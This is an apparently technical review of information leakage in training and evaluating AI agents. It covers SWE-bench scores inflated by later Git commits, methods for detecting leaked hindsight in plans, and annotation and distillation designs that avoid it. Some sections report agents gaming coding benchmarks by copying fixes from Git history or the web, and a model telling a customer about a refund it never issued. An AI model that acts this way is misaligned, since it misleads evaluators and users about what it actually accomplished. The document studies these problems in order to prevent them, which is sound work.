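Early evidence suggested that agents rarely found the answer this way. In late 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

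Later models made more use of the history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares 13 models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench-Pro, with and without the later commits. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Solved with later commits | Solved without them | Change in rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 1st to 2nd |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 3rd to 8th |
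| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 4th to 3rd |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | No change (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | 6th to 4th |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 8th to 11th |

Many neighbouring scores are too close to rank with confidence, but Opus 4.6's score fell too far to dismiss the drop as chance. The leak changed how the models compared as well as their scores, because only some of them searched the Git history. Prompts can also affect scores. When instructed to inspect the Git history, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of tasks with the later commits present, compared with 49.68% under its usual instructions without them.

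The leak also affected tests in other programming languages. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that prepared SWE-bench-Multilingual removed later commits from Python projects but left them in the others. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher than before, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points.

Agents can also find the fix on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, used a model to examine 731 attempts by Opus 4.8. It reports that the agent looked up the fix online in 57% of them and took it from the Git history in 9%. When the agent had no access to the history or most of the web, its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as documentation and older commits.

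Jain also found that Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, compared with nearly 7 points in the other comparison, even though that comparison kept the older commits. The two tests used different software and prompts to run the agent, and Jain notes that prompts affect how often agents look for the fix. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the whole test set-up, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct old scores. SWE-bench has since removed later commits from its task images, although copies made before the change still contain them.

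### What a sound test needs

A sound test runs the planner and executor on the task in a working environment, then checks the result. In the umbrella example, it would check which umbrella is in the basket. The guessing planner would still succeed one time in ten, but the careful planner would get credit for finding the right one.

Even live execution can overstate a planner's ability if the environment is the same every time, as in Mao and colleagues' courier game, because the planner can succeed with facts it memorized from leaked training plans. Developers can expose such memorization by changing order numbers, product positions and other episode-specific facts between training and testing.

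At every later step, the agent should receive the plans it wrote, including the bad ones. The developer may substitute an annotated plan in a separate test of the executor, as long as they report that score as an upper limit. Running the same executor with two different planners shows how much the choice of planner matters in use.

The agent's inputs should contain only what was available at the moment of each decision. For documents, this requires reliable publication times. Wang treats an article with a date but no time as published at the end of that day, so an error will usually make the news available late instead of early. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) applies the rule to agents that collect their own financial data. Programs check the data and the backtest, and any use of later information makes the run fail.

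Software tasks need limits on access to both the project's history and the network. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in one set of tasks with cleaned-up histories, agents still downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Its developers responded with rules that limit which sites and pages each task may reach and that tighten before the agent's first command.

None of these limits can remove what the model remembers from training. Asking about events that have not happened yet would avoid this problem, but as Chi and colleagues point out, the answers may take weeks or months to arrive, and nobody can rerun the test later under the same conditions.

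## How can leakage be detected?

The easiest method is to search the training text for phrases that show the annotator had seen the answer. *RoboPIN* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with the training data for a model that answers questions about images of rooms and objects. An annotating model received each question with its correct answer and wrote reasoning that led to that answer. A filter then discarded any reasoning that contained phrases such as "based on the provided answer".

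A phrase filter takes almost no compute, but it detects leakage only when the text openly refers to the hidden information. The step "open result 7" passes whether the annotator worked out the number from the current page or copied it from a later one. A filter can also discard good text. The model in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* used words such as "hint" to refer to its hidden information, but a filter for that word would also remove a legitimate account-recovery plan that mentions a "password hint". Huang and colleagues give no figures for either kind of error.

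They also discarded reasoning that contained "wait" and similar words, because they took hesitation as a sign that the annotator had started from the wrong objects. But in Kim and colleagues' comparison, a model without the solution expressed doubt far more often than one that had it. Filtering out hesitation therefore favours text that reads as if its writer knew the answer. The remaining reasoning contains little doubt and no admission that the annotator knew the answer, even though the annotator chose every step knowing where the steps had to lead.

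### Tracing each detail to a source

In a source check, the developer looks in the history for support for each name, number and choice in a plan. A program can do much of this for names and numbers by searching the history first and then the later part of the trajectory. If a plan mentions order 178 and that number occurs only on later pages, it probably leaked. If the number occurs nowhere in the trajectory, the annotator probably invented it.

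One of Huang and colleagues' rules used separate programs to locate the relevant objects in each image, then discarded reasoning whose coordinates did not match. The student sees the same images, so the coordinates have a legitimate source.

A search of this kind will also flag useful facts about a website. The "Show Report" button and order 178 both appear only on a later page. Searching other trajectories from the same site can separate the two, because the button will appear on nearly every visit to that page and the order on few. But some developers reset a test shop to the same state before each task. Order 178 may then appear in many trajectories, and the program would classify it as a regular feature of the site, which is correct only if the planner will never work in another shop.

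Leaked choices are harder to detect than leaked numbers, because the chosen item may already appear in the history. Suppose the opening page lists twenty orders, and the agent can identify the right one only after opening several. If the plan picks order 178 at the opening page, a text match will find that number in the history, though nothing there favours it over the other nineteen. The shortened search for "chloe" would pass this check in the same way. The check has to find a reason for the choice in the history, not just matching text.

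An unsupported detail may also be an ordinary guess. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes planners that rely only on verified observations from planners that plan all the way to the goal and fill the gaps with assumptions. The second kind will fail many source checks even without leakage. Its guesses will be right no more often than the history allows, while leaked details will nearly always be right, but a developer needs many plans to tell the two apart this way.

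### Using a model as the judge

A language model can look for kinds of support that string matching cannot find. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, published a full procedure for a related problem. They had one model write forecasting questions from news articles that already contained the answers. One question was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The background to a question, or the rules for settling it, could give the answer away, so a second model checked each question under these instructions:

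1. Extract the correct answer.
2. Go separately through the background, the source that will settle the question, the date and the required answer format. Leave the title alone.
3. Treat as a leak any direct mention of all or part of the answer, and any specific outcome close enough to reveal it.
4. For each part, write either "No leakage found" or "Leakage found" with a reason and a replacement.
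5. In the replacement, use a generic false answer far from the real one, and change nothing else.

A program then searched for exact matches with the answer and discarded any question that still had one.

The question writer's prompt told it not to reveal the answer, yet over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. The judge dealt with about 90% of these, and string matching caught the rest. The whole stage discarded 6,760 of 157,260 questions, or about 4%, roughly the share that the judge would have missed. An instruction not to leak was weak protection on its own here, and the same may be true for plan annotators.

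These figures cover only exact repetitions of the answer. Chandak and colleagues do not report how often the judge missed indirect hints or damaged sound questions. In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed. The leaks were in the model's input, so it could learn to copy an answer instead of forecasting it, as an executor can copy a name from a leaked plan.

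A plan has no single answer for the judge to extract, so the judge would need a list of everything the future reveals, such as order numbers, search results and failed attempts. It would have to compare this list with each step and each piece of reasoning. It would also need the history to accept details the user had supplied.

A judge that knows what happened may also see hints in text that contains none. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a judge finds the point where a written solution first states its answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem, infer an unstated answer or combine clues from separate steps. This reduces false alarms, but a judge following the same rules would miss a leak split across two steps, such as a plan that goes to the second page of results in one step and opens the third item in the next.

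Developers can estimate a judge's error rate by labelling a sample themselves. *Reasoning that Travels* inspected 50 examples from each dataset where it used a model judge. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) labelled 100, 37 and 68 sentences from three datasets to validate its leak detectors. Samples of this size can expose a bad judge but cannot establish that a judge is very good, because even 50 correct verdicts in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

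### Comparing probabilities with and without the future

The probability test measures how much easier a plan becomes to predict once a model has seen the future. The developer has a model score the plan twice, once with the history and the future and once with the history alone:

s(P) = Σₜ [log₂ p(Pₜ | H, F, P₍earlier₎) − log₂ p(Pₜ | H, P₍earlier₎)].

Pₜ is the t-th token of the plan, and P₍earlier₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. Robert and Qader describe the corresponding quantity in self-distillation as pointwise mutual information. Its average is the conditional mutual information that *DemoPSD* (2026) uses to express leakage, and this also defines leakage for plans.

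Suppose the plan is to search for umbrellas, open result 7 and click "Move to Trolley". The search will return eight equally likely results, and the button is on a page the planner has not seen. A model given the future predicts both details with certainty. Without the future, it gives result 7 a probability of 1/8 and the button's unusual name a probability of 1/64.

| Detail in the plan | Probability with the future | Probability without it | Score | Score after the model has also seen other visits to the site |
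|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| "Move to Trolley" | 1 | 1/64 | 6 bits | 0 bits |

The number 7 scores log₂ 1 − log₂ 1/8 = 3 bits. If the plan mentions result 7 again, the later mention scores about zero, because the number is already in the preceding text. The button's name scores twice as high as the leak, although it is a regular feature of the environment that a planner can and should learn. Deleting the highest-scoring words would therefore remove the button's name before the leaked number.

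The last column shows a remedy, which is to give the model records of other visits to the site in both conditions. The model can then predict the button without access to the future, but it still cannot predict which result will be right this time. The records must exclude the trajectory that the plan came from.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measurement to show how a hidden reference changes a teacher's predictions. A student attempted each of 512 mathematics problems four times in each of two response modes. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the difference between the log-probabilities of a teacher with the reference and the student without it, averaged over the tokens of each attempt. An average suits comparisons between whole attempts, but it would hide a leak in a plan. Three bits averaged over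 60 tokens come to only 0.05 bits per token, so a developer looking for leaks should examine individual tokens.

Even a high-scoring token may not contain a fact. Zhang and colleagues tried six versions of the reference, from the bare answer to a complete solution, and all six lowered the average probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check". Robert and Qader add that a teacher with the solution favours certain connecting words. The two conditions must also match in everything except access to information about the future. In some of Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the teacher was set to reason at length and the student to answer directly, so the two would have differed even without a reference.

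If the baseline, the plan's probability without the future, comes from a model that predicts the annotator's plans poorly, the average score will be too high. The excess is the KL divergence between the annotator's actual distribution of plans, averaged over possible futures, and the distribution the model predicts.

Those habits matter for the two annotators in the kettle example, who can write the same sentence although only one of them leaks. A general-purpose model would score that sentence the same for both. To tell them apart, the developer has to find out what each annotator would have written if the kettle had been somewhere else.

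### Changing the future

A substitution test detects leakage directly. The developer gives the annotator the same history with two different futures and compares the plans. For example, the right umbrella might be the seventh result in one future and the second in the other. If the plan changes from "open result 7" to "open result 2", the annotator is using the future. A step such as "open the cheapest one that folds" would stay the same. So would the name of the button, because the website works the same way in both futures.

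Leakage is zero exactly when the annotator's plans have the same probabilities under every future that the history and the regularities allow, so a developer can test for it by comparing those probabilities under different futures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities as the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 bits, when the sets are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no plan in common. Comparing two futures can therefore reveal at most 1 bit of leakage. To measure all 3 bits in the umbrella example, the developer would have to try all eight futures.

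The closest published use is in mathematics. For each of 500 problems, Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, gave a teacher two correct solutions, one at a time, and had it predict how a student's unfinished attempt should continue. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the predictions changed with the solution. In the example they print, only one token was among the teacher's five most likely next tokens under both solutions.

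Both solutions were correct, so the change reflected their wording, order or method rather than a different answer. This kind of dependence can be harmless, as when two routes to the contributors page are equally good. Saadi and Wang similarly note that their measure is not based on the assumption that all valid solutions should produce identical predictions. A developer who finds that a plan has changed still has to check how it changed.

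Other researchers replace the solution with one from a different problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this while keeping the problem and the student's text fixed, and repeats the comparison with three pairings of problems. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the teacher sees another problem's solution throughout training.

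Zhang and colleagues' results show why such controls are useful. One of their student models gained 2.41 percentage points when its teacher had the correct answer, 1.80 points when the teacher had no answer, and 1.67 points when the teacher had the answer to another problem. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with the correct answer, and the differences between the three figures were smaller than the uncertainty in each.

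For plans, the original future and its substitute both have to be possible continuations of the same history. If the substitute came from an unrelated task, the annotator might change its plan only because the record no longer made sense. A developer could, for example, replace order 178 with order 212 everywhere after the decision, including in comments on actions and in the final message. Rerunning the task on a copy of the site with different data would take more work but would keep the rest of the record consistent.

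A model annotator's plans also vary from run to run. The developer should have the annotator write several plans for each future, and count a difference between futures only if it exceeds the usual variation among plans for the same future. With human annotators, different people should work on each version, because someone who sees both may remember the first.

This test misses any fact that the developer didn't think to change. For example, swapping order numbers would not reveal that an annotator wrote "Library near CMU" because its input showed "Library at CMU" failing. Detecting that leak would require an altered future in which the first search succeeded. The test also requires access to the annotator, so someone who receives only a finished dataset must rely on source checks and probabilities.

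### Testing the trained planner

A leak in the data matters only if it changes what the planner does. To test this, a developer can give the trained planner requests that omit a fact it will need, and count how often its plans state that fact anyway. For example, if a request is to cancel the most recent pending order, any order number in the opening plan would count. The developer should run the same requests on the planner before training, because language models also invent details for other reasons. A second planner trained on clean plans would be a better comparison.

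*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) reports a similar count for models that learned mathematics from a teacher with access to solutions they could not see. A program scans 5,000 responses from each trained version for references to a solution the model does not have, unexplained certainty about the answer, and clues that are not in the problem. A response that breaks several rules is counted once. Like a phrase filter, these rules can miss a model that uses a hidden shortcut without showing any of these signs.

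Developers should also check an agent's reports against its actions. Zou and colleagues put records of successful runs into a model's prompt. The most detailed records of customer-service tasks included order numbers, prices and refund amounts. The model sometimes reported a result instead of producing it, which in practice could mean telling a customer about a refund it had not issued. In this study the records were in the prompt, but a planner trained on leaked plans could learn to do the same.

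A developer who knows which training plans leaked can test for memorization. The developer gives the planner the request from one of those plans again and compares the probability of the leaked number with those of the other numbers the search could have returned. If all eight probabilities are near 1/8, the planner has learned to guess, but if the leaked number's probability is near 1, the planner has memorized that example. Neither result shows how often the planner will invent numbers on new requests, so the count is still needed.

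### Traces of individual training records

Hidden information can leave traces in a student even if the student never repeats it. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The students trained on-policy, and each record was a question with a reference answer that only the teacher saw.

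Lu and colleagues trained five students in each of three subjects (mathematics, medical questions and programming), for 15 models in all. For each model, they tested 512 records used in training and 512 that were not. Their method has three steps:

1. The trained student writes eight new responses to the question, this time with the reference answer in its prompt.
2. The student and eight comparison models, trained on other records, score every token of these responses without the reference answer. The gap at each token is the student's log-probability minus the highest log-probability from any comparison model.
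3. The gaps are averaged, with full weight for positive gaps and a small weight for negative ones. A higher average suggests that the record was in the training data.

They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their method averaged 0.875 across the 15 models, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each model. When the existing methods used the same newly written responses, the best of them averaged 0.826. Much of the improvement therefore came from examining what the student writes.

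The usual test measures how well the student predicts the reference answer, and it can miss these traces almost completely. On one mathematics model it scored 0.516, while the new method scored 0.916. Only about 7% of the tokens had positive gaps, so an ordinary average would hide the signal. The new method identified 41.8% of the training records at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other records. Without access to the student's probabilities, it still scored between 0.660 and 0.854.

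Training a small set of extra weights with clipped updates and added noise brought the scores close to 0.5, but reduced the student's gain on a mathematics competition from 5.00 to 1.67 percentage points. Training the extra weights without noise gave a gain of 2.50 points but left the records detectable.

These results show that a record influenced the student, but not that the student depends on facts it won't have when it is used. A student could show the same trace if it had learned a sound general method from a reference answer. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the answer from that of the question, because the student never trained on the questions in the other 512 records. A sharper test would train two students on the same questions with different reference answers, then check whether the answers each student's teacher had seen can be identified from that student's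 responses.

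## How can annotators use the future without revealing it?

Developers can delete plans that leak information about the future, but changing how annotators write plans preserves more of the useful knowledge hindsight provides, such as which buttons a site has. Annotation methods differ mainly in how much of the future the annotator sees while writing. Some show the annotator all of it and restrict what it may write, while others show it none, or only a hint after a failed attempt, and use the future to check its work.

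### Full access with sealed fields

The simplest design is to instruct the annotator not to reveal the future, which needs only a longer prompt. Examples are Erdogan and colleagues' rule against describing later search results and Choudhury and Sodhi's instruction to their teacher. *Agent-Editing World Model* uses a more detailed version for programming tasks. The annotator reads a complete successful run, labels one action as critical, exploratory or noisy, and explains the label twice. One explanation is a short rationale that may draw on the whole run but is not used as a training target. The other is the reasoning that the student learns from, which may use only information the agent had before it acted.

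While writing that reasoning, the annotator must treat the following as sealed:

- the result of the action and all later messages
- the final evaluation, including the score
- a review of the whole run, which a model wrote beforehand to guide the labelling

The annotator must then trace every factual claim to the task, an earlier message, or the agent's proposed action and the thinking behind it. It removes any claim it can't trace and avoids words such as "later" and "eventually".

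The review stays sealed even where it describes events from before the action, because the wording of those descriptions "was generated with hindsight". Suppose an account page lists twenty orders, and the agent discovers several steps later that it should cancel order 178. A review written afterwards might mention that "the account page lists order 178". This is true and would pass a source check, but a writer without hindsight would have no reason to single out that order.

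The sealing relies only on an instruction to "mentally mask" the sealed material, all of which is still in the annotator's input. A stricter method would use two calls to the model. The first would read the whole run and choose the label, and the second would write the reasoning from the history, the proposed action and the label. The reasoning could then depend on the future only through the label, which has three possible values and therefore carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits.

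A separate audit provides some protection against leaks. The auditor has access to the full run and rejects reasoning that states a fact first revealed after the action, but accepts a prediction worded as uncertain. It also scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on five qualities and requires at least 3 on each. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes and audits the annotations, so the audit may miss the same hints of the future that the model missed when writing.

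The model trained on this data scored 70.5% at labelling new actions, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model tested. The score is an average over the three labels that accounts for both missed and false labels. This result supports the training data as a whole, but doesn't show how much the sealing contributed.

### Why an instruction is not enough

An annotator can ignore an instruction, as Chandak and colleagues' question writer often did. Even one that obeys may depend heavily on the information it was told to hide. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led to those answers. In some versions, they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

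They measured how many distinctive words the reasoning shared with the answer, and how much easier the reasoning made the answer to predict. They also measured how strongly the answer guided the writing:

D = (1/T) Σₜ [U(Rₜ | Q, R₍earlier₎) − U(Rₜ | Q, A, R₍earlier₎)].

Q is the question, A is the answer, Rₜ is the t-th of the T tokens in the reasoning, and U is uncertainty, as in the definition of leakage. D is the average drop in uncertainty about the next token when the model is given the answer. If the model's probabilities were exact, the average of T × D over many texts would equal the number of bits of information the reasoning carries about the answer.

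The instruction reduced the overlap in words but increased D. Models trained on the resulting reasoning performed worse than models trained on reasoning written without the instruction. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model that must avoid the answer may similarly have to keep track of it at every step. The measurements show stronger dependence but don't establish this explanation.

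A plan annotator could respond to a ban in the same way. If it is told not to write "order 178", it might write "the pending order with the blue raincoat", which identifies the same order through another unseen fact. A search for leaked numbers would miss this, so the plan would appear to have improved. Peng and colleagues tested general questions rather than agent tasks, so the size of the effect on plans is unknown.

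### Withholding the future

An annotator cannot reveal what it has never seen. *Agent-Editing World Model* uses this approach for a different part of its data, in which a model corrects an agent's unhelpful steps:

1. An agent proposes its next step, and a judge that sees only the history and the proposal labels the step noisy.
2. A stronger model writes new reasoning and a new action from the same information.
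3. The new action runs in the real environment.
4. An auditor reads what happened next. It keeps the example only if the new action was clearly better than the old one and led to real progress.

Corrections made from the history alone can be useful. *Agent-Editing World Model* trained the same agent on two equally large sets of successful runs. The agent produced one set alone, and in the other a trained model replaced the agent's noisy steps during the run. Training on the corrected runs gave scores 2.2 to 2.6 points higher across search, terminal and programming tasks. The correcting model had learned from both sealed and withheld annotations, so the gain does not show which of the two worked better.

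Withholding requires many attempts when correct ones are rare, and each attempt means running an agent through the task. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the annotator needs 1/p attempts on average for each accepted plan, which is two at p = 0.5 and 50 at p = 0.02.

A limit on attempts limits the annotator's work but removes hard tasks from the data, and hindsight would have been most useful on those tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.5 chance of success on each attempt, the other half have a 0.02 chance, and the annotator gets four attempts at each task. It will solve 94% of the easier tasks and 8% of the harder ones, so the harder tasks will make up only about 8% of the dataset.

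Lucky guesses also pass the check, just as they stay in the data when developers keep only successful runs. The accepted plans can therefore contain information about the future even though their writer never saw it.

A developer can remove most of these guesses by rerunning each accepted plan on a copy of the site with the results reshuffled. A plan that compares the results would pass again, but a guess among eight results would pass only one time in eight. This requires a site the developer can alter.

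*Agent-Editing World Model* instructs the auditor of corrections not to check separately for leaked future information. That is reasonable as far as the writer's knowledge is concerned, but selection can still favour lucky actions. The auditor does reject unsupported claims, which should remove guesses stated as facts, but a guess with a plausible reason could still pass.

### Hints after a failed attempt

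Some of the tasks lost when the reference answer is withheld need only a small correction. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the answer hidden but give the annotator a hint when it fails. Their tasks are questions about long documents with invented, altered or obscure content, so that a model has to use the document instead of its memory. Each question has a reference answer and about seven yes-or-no requirements for a good response.

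At first, the annotating model receives only the document and the question. It picks out the relevant rules and then answers. A judge with the reference answer and all the requirements checks the result. If the attempt fails, the annotator receives one requirement that it missed and tries again, without ever receiving the reference answer.

Of 25,060 candidate responses, 21,297 passed. Jin and colleagues then chose one for each of 4,179 questions, favouring reasoning that would be easier for the student model to learn from.

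They compared this data with reasoning written by a model that could see the answer. The table gives the percentage of 1,899 test tasks that each student completed. A task counted as completed only if the response met every requirement.

| Training data | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.06 | 3.04 |
| Answers without reasoning | 9.32 | 4.25 |
| Reasoning written with the answer in view | 8.59 | 2.71 |
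| Context-CoT | 12.85 | 7.57 |

Training on reasoning written with the answer in view did not help either student. The larger student completed 163 tasks afterward, nine fewer than before, which could be due to chance. After training on the Context-CoT data, it completed 244, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Hiding the answer accounts for only part of the gap. When Jin and colleagues trained the larger student on data made without the stage that combines hidden answers, checks and hints, its score fell from 12.85% to 11.07%. That stage also discards wrong answers, so the 1.78-point drop doesn't measure leakage alone. The remaining 2.48 points of the gap over the answer-in-view version must come from other differences, such as picking out the rules first and choosing reasoning to suit the student.

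The documents contain what the student needs, so a hint usually points to something the student could have found. Hints about web tasks are riskier. The hint "The order must be pending" is safe if the user asked for a pending order, but "Try a broader term when the first search fails" could reveal that this particular search failed.

Repeated rejections can also reveal the right answer. An annotator that remembers its failed attempts can try eight search results one by one and will name the right one in 4.5 attempts on average. To prevent this, a developer could start each attempt without any memory of earlier ones, or have the judge reject any result number that the history does not support, even if it is correct.

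### Reconstructing the action

Reasoning that leads to an action differs from a justification composed afterwards. Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Recon* with a person who orders orange juice at a café. "I like orange juice" explains the choice, whereas "I was feeling thirsty" fits ordering water just as well. Their method looks for reasoning that explains the choice by testing whether a model can recover the action from it.

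They applied it to predicting what people will say next, using records of two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. It has three steps:

1. A model reads a conversation and the person's actual reply, then writes four possible trains of thought. Its prompt forbids it to quote or refer to the reply.
2. For each train of thought, a model receives the conversation and that reasoning, but not the reply, and writes a reply of its own.
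3. A judge compares the four replies with the real one, and the train of thought behind the closest match goes into the data.

To test the data, Zhu and colleagues put past examples with their reasoning into a model's prompt and had the model reply to a new conversation. The comparison method used a single justification for each past example, with no selection. Excluding ties, Recon produced the closer reply in 54.7% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini.

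The model that judged these comparisons had also selected the reasoning. With a judge from another company, the 54.7% fell to 52.1% (95% interval 50.4% to 53.9%), so the advantage is probably real but small. Two people who compared 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini replies preferred Recon's in 60.7% of cases on average, again without ties.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to write the reasoning, rewarding them for successful reconstruction and penalizing them for copying the reply. On the prime ministers' data, this training raised the figure to 70.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.0%, which means no advantage.

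They also tried a version of withholding. A model wrote both the reasoning and the reply without seeing the real reply, and its reward depended only on how well the two replies matched. Examples with its reasoning won 38.4% of comparisons. Reasoning that leads to an accurate action may therefore still not be useful to another model.

Reconstruction favours reasoning that makes the answer easy to predict, which Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The conflict is smaller in Zhu and colleagues' setting, because a model can learn a lasting preference, such as a taste for orange juice, from other examples of the same person. When Zhu and colleagues used one justice's examples to predict the other, Recon's share of wins on the Supreme Court data fell from 61.3% to 49.0%. The selected reasoning therefore seems to contain lasting facts about a person.

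A fact specific to one episode would also score well. "The seventh result looks best" makes the recorded click easy to recover, but a planner could not have known it. For plans, the second model could receive the proposed step and the page the executor will see at that step. "Open the cheapest one that folds" would then lead to the right umbrella as reliably as "open result 7", and a source check could reject the numbered version. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method on plans.

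### Replacing specifics with general ideas

Annotators can also extract the strategy from a finished task and leave out the details. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) propose this for mathematical proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. They have written software for the method but have not tested whether it improves a model.

A model first writes a detailed plan from a theorem and its proof. It then condenses that plan into a coarse idea without access to the proof, so the coarse idea cannot contain more information about the proof than the detailed plan. During training, the model also learns the reverse order, predicting a coarse idea from the theorem alone and then refining it. For a formula about the sum of the first m whole numbers, the coarse idea might be to use induction, and the detailed plan would explain how to get from m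 to m + 1.

The prompts ask for ideas that someone could plausibly have followed from the start. The model that writes the first examples must also explain, in one sentence, why its plan meets this condition. Because a model may not follow these instructions, Simon and colleagues add an optional check. The model writes several sets of ideas for each theorem, then attempts the proof with each set without seeing the known proof. A set scores higher when more attempts succeed, and loses points if its coarse idea is not much shorter than its detailed plan.

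Simon and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that the idea helped, because the model may have solved the problem without using it. Attempts in which the model is not given an idea would provide a baseline.

Peng and colleagues tested a form of abstraction. Their model first writes a skeleton of steps, each with a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description. The description may be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. All three measures of dependence on the answer fell, even though the answer remained visible throughout.

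When models were only prompted to use this format, they sometimes left out labels or put details of the answer into the skeleton. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a model to write in the format and used its output as training data. Student models trained on that output scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning from a model told to hide the answer.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* trains an agent to predict likely pitfalls before it acts, and reports gains in all six training set-ups on ALFWorld and in five of six on WebShop.

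General wording can still reveal the future, as the choice of a broader search term did in the "Chloe tank" example. Annotators can avoid this more easily in proofs than in web tasks, because the theorem determines which ideas can work.

### One plan under five designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel their most recent pending order, and the planner starts from the shop's home page. In the recorded run, the agent opened My Orders and found that the newest order, number 181, had already shipped, so it cancelled the next one, number 178. An annotator who could see the whole run wrote, "Open My Orders, skip the first order and cancel order 178."

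The order number and the advice to skip the first order both leak hindsight. The table shows how each design could repair the plan and what could still go wrong.

| Design | What the annotator sees | Rewritten plan | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed fields | The whole run, with rules about what to leave out | Open My Orders, find the most recent pending order and cancel it. | The annotator may add a warning about shipped orders only when it knows that the newest one has shipped. |
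| Withholding | The request and the home page | Open My Orders, show only pending orders, sort them by date and cancel the newest. | "Cancel the top order" fails here, but would pass in any run where the top order was pending. |
| Hints after failure | The request and the home page, then the hint "the order must be pending" | Open My Orders, check each status from the newest order down and cancel the first pending one. | A hint such as "it is not the top order" would put the leak back. |
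| Reconstruction | The whole run; a second model sees only the plan and the list of orders | Open My Orders and cancel the newest order whose status is pending. | "Cancel order 178" leads to the same click, so the plan also needs a source check. |
| Abstraction | The whole run | Find the order that fits the request, confirm its status and cancel it. | The plan no longer mentions My Orders, which is a regularity worth learning. |

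## Which training methods remove dependence on hidden information?

Careful annotation reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them, and some hidden information is too useful to give up. Developers can also change the training method so that a teacher uses the hidden information while the student learns only what it can act on. Many of these methods limit the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

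### Two directions of KL divergence

If a teacher chooses action a with probability q(a) and a student chooses it with probability p(a), then

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) log₂ [q(a)/p(a)].

The logarithm measures, in bits, how far the student's probability for an action falls below the teacher's, and the sum averages this over the teacher's actions. This is the forward divergence, KL(q‖p). Swapping q and p gives the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), which averages over the student's actions and usually has a different value.

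Suppose menus A and B both lead to a report, but menu C does not. The teacher opens A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The table compares this teacher with two students.

| Student | Opens A | Opens B | Opens C | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one menu | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.79 bits | 0.84 bits |
| Chooses evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.46 bits | 0.98 bits |

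The student that chooses evenly has the lower forward divergence because it often takes each of the teacher's actions, even though it opens the wrong menu a third of the time. The student that commits to menu A has the lower reverse divergence because it rarely does anything the teacher would avoid. In general, as Robert and Qader explain, the forward divergence pushes a student to cover all the teacher's options, and the reverse divergence pushes it to settle on one.

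The direction also affects what a student learns from hidden information. A student that minimizes the forward divergence learns the average of the teacher's probabilities, as described earlier. One that minimizes the reverse divergence learns their geometric mean instead, taken over every hidden fact c that fits the history h and rescaled to add up to 1:

p(a|h) ∝ exp[Σ_c P(c|h) log q(a|h,c)].

An action scores well in this formula only if the teacher might choose it whatever the hidden fact was. Suppose one of eight search results is right, and the teacher knows which. The teacher opens the right result 90% of the time, compares the results first 5% of the time, and opens one of the seven wrong results at random 5% of the time. A student that learns the ordinary average compares the results 5% of the time, while one that learns the geometric mean compares them 32% of the time. If the teacher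 never compares the results, neither student will learn to compare them.

### π-Distill: one model in both roles

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* introduces π-Distill, which trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes hidden information, while the student's contains only the task and the history. The two roles share weights, so training one also changes the other.

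Let o be everything the model writes in an episode and R(o) the reward it earns. The teacher's objective is

J_teacher = E_{o∼T}[R(o)] − β KL(T‖S),

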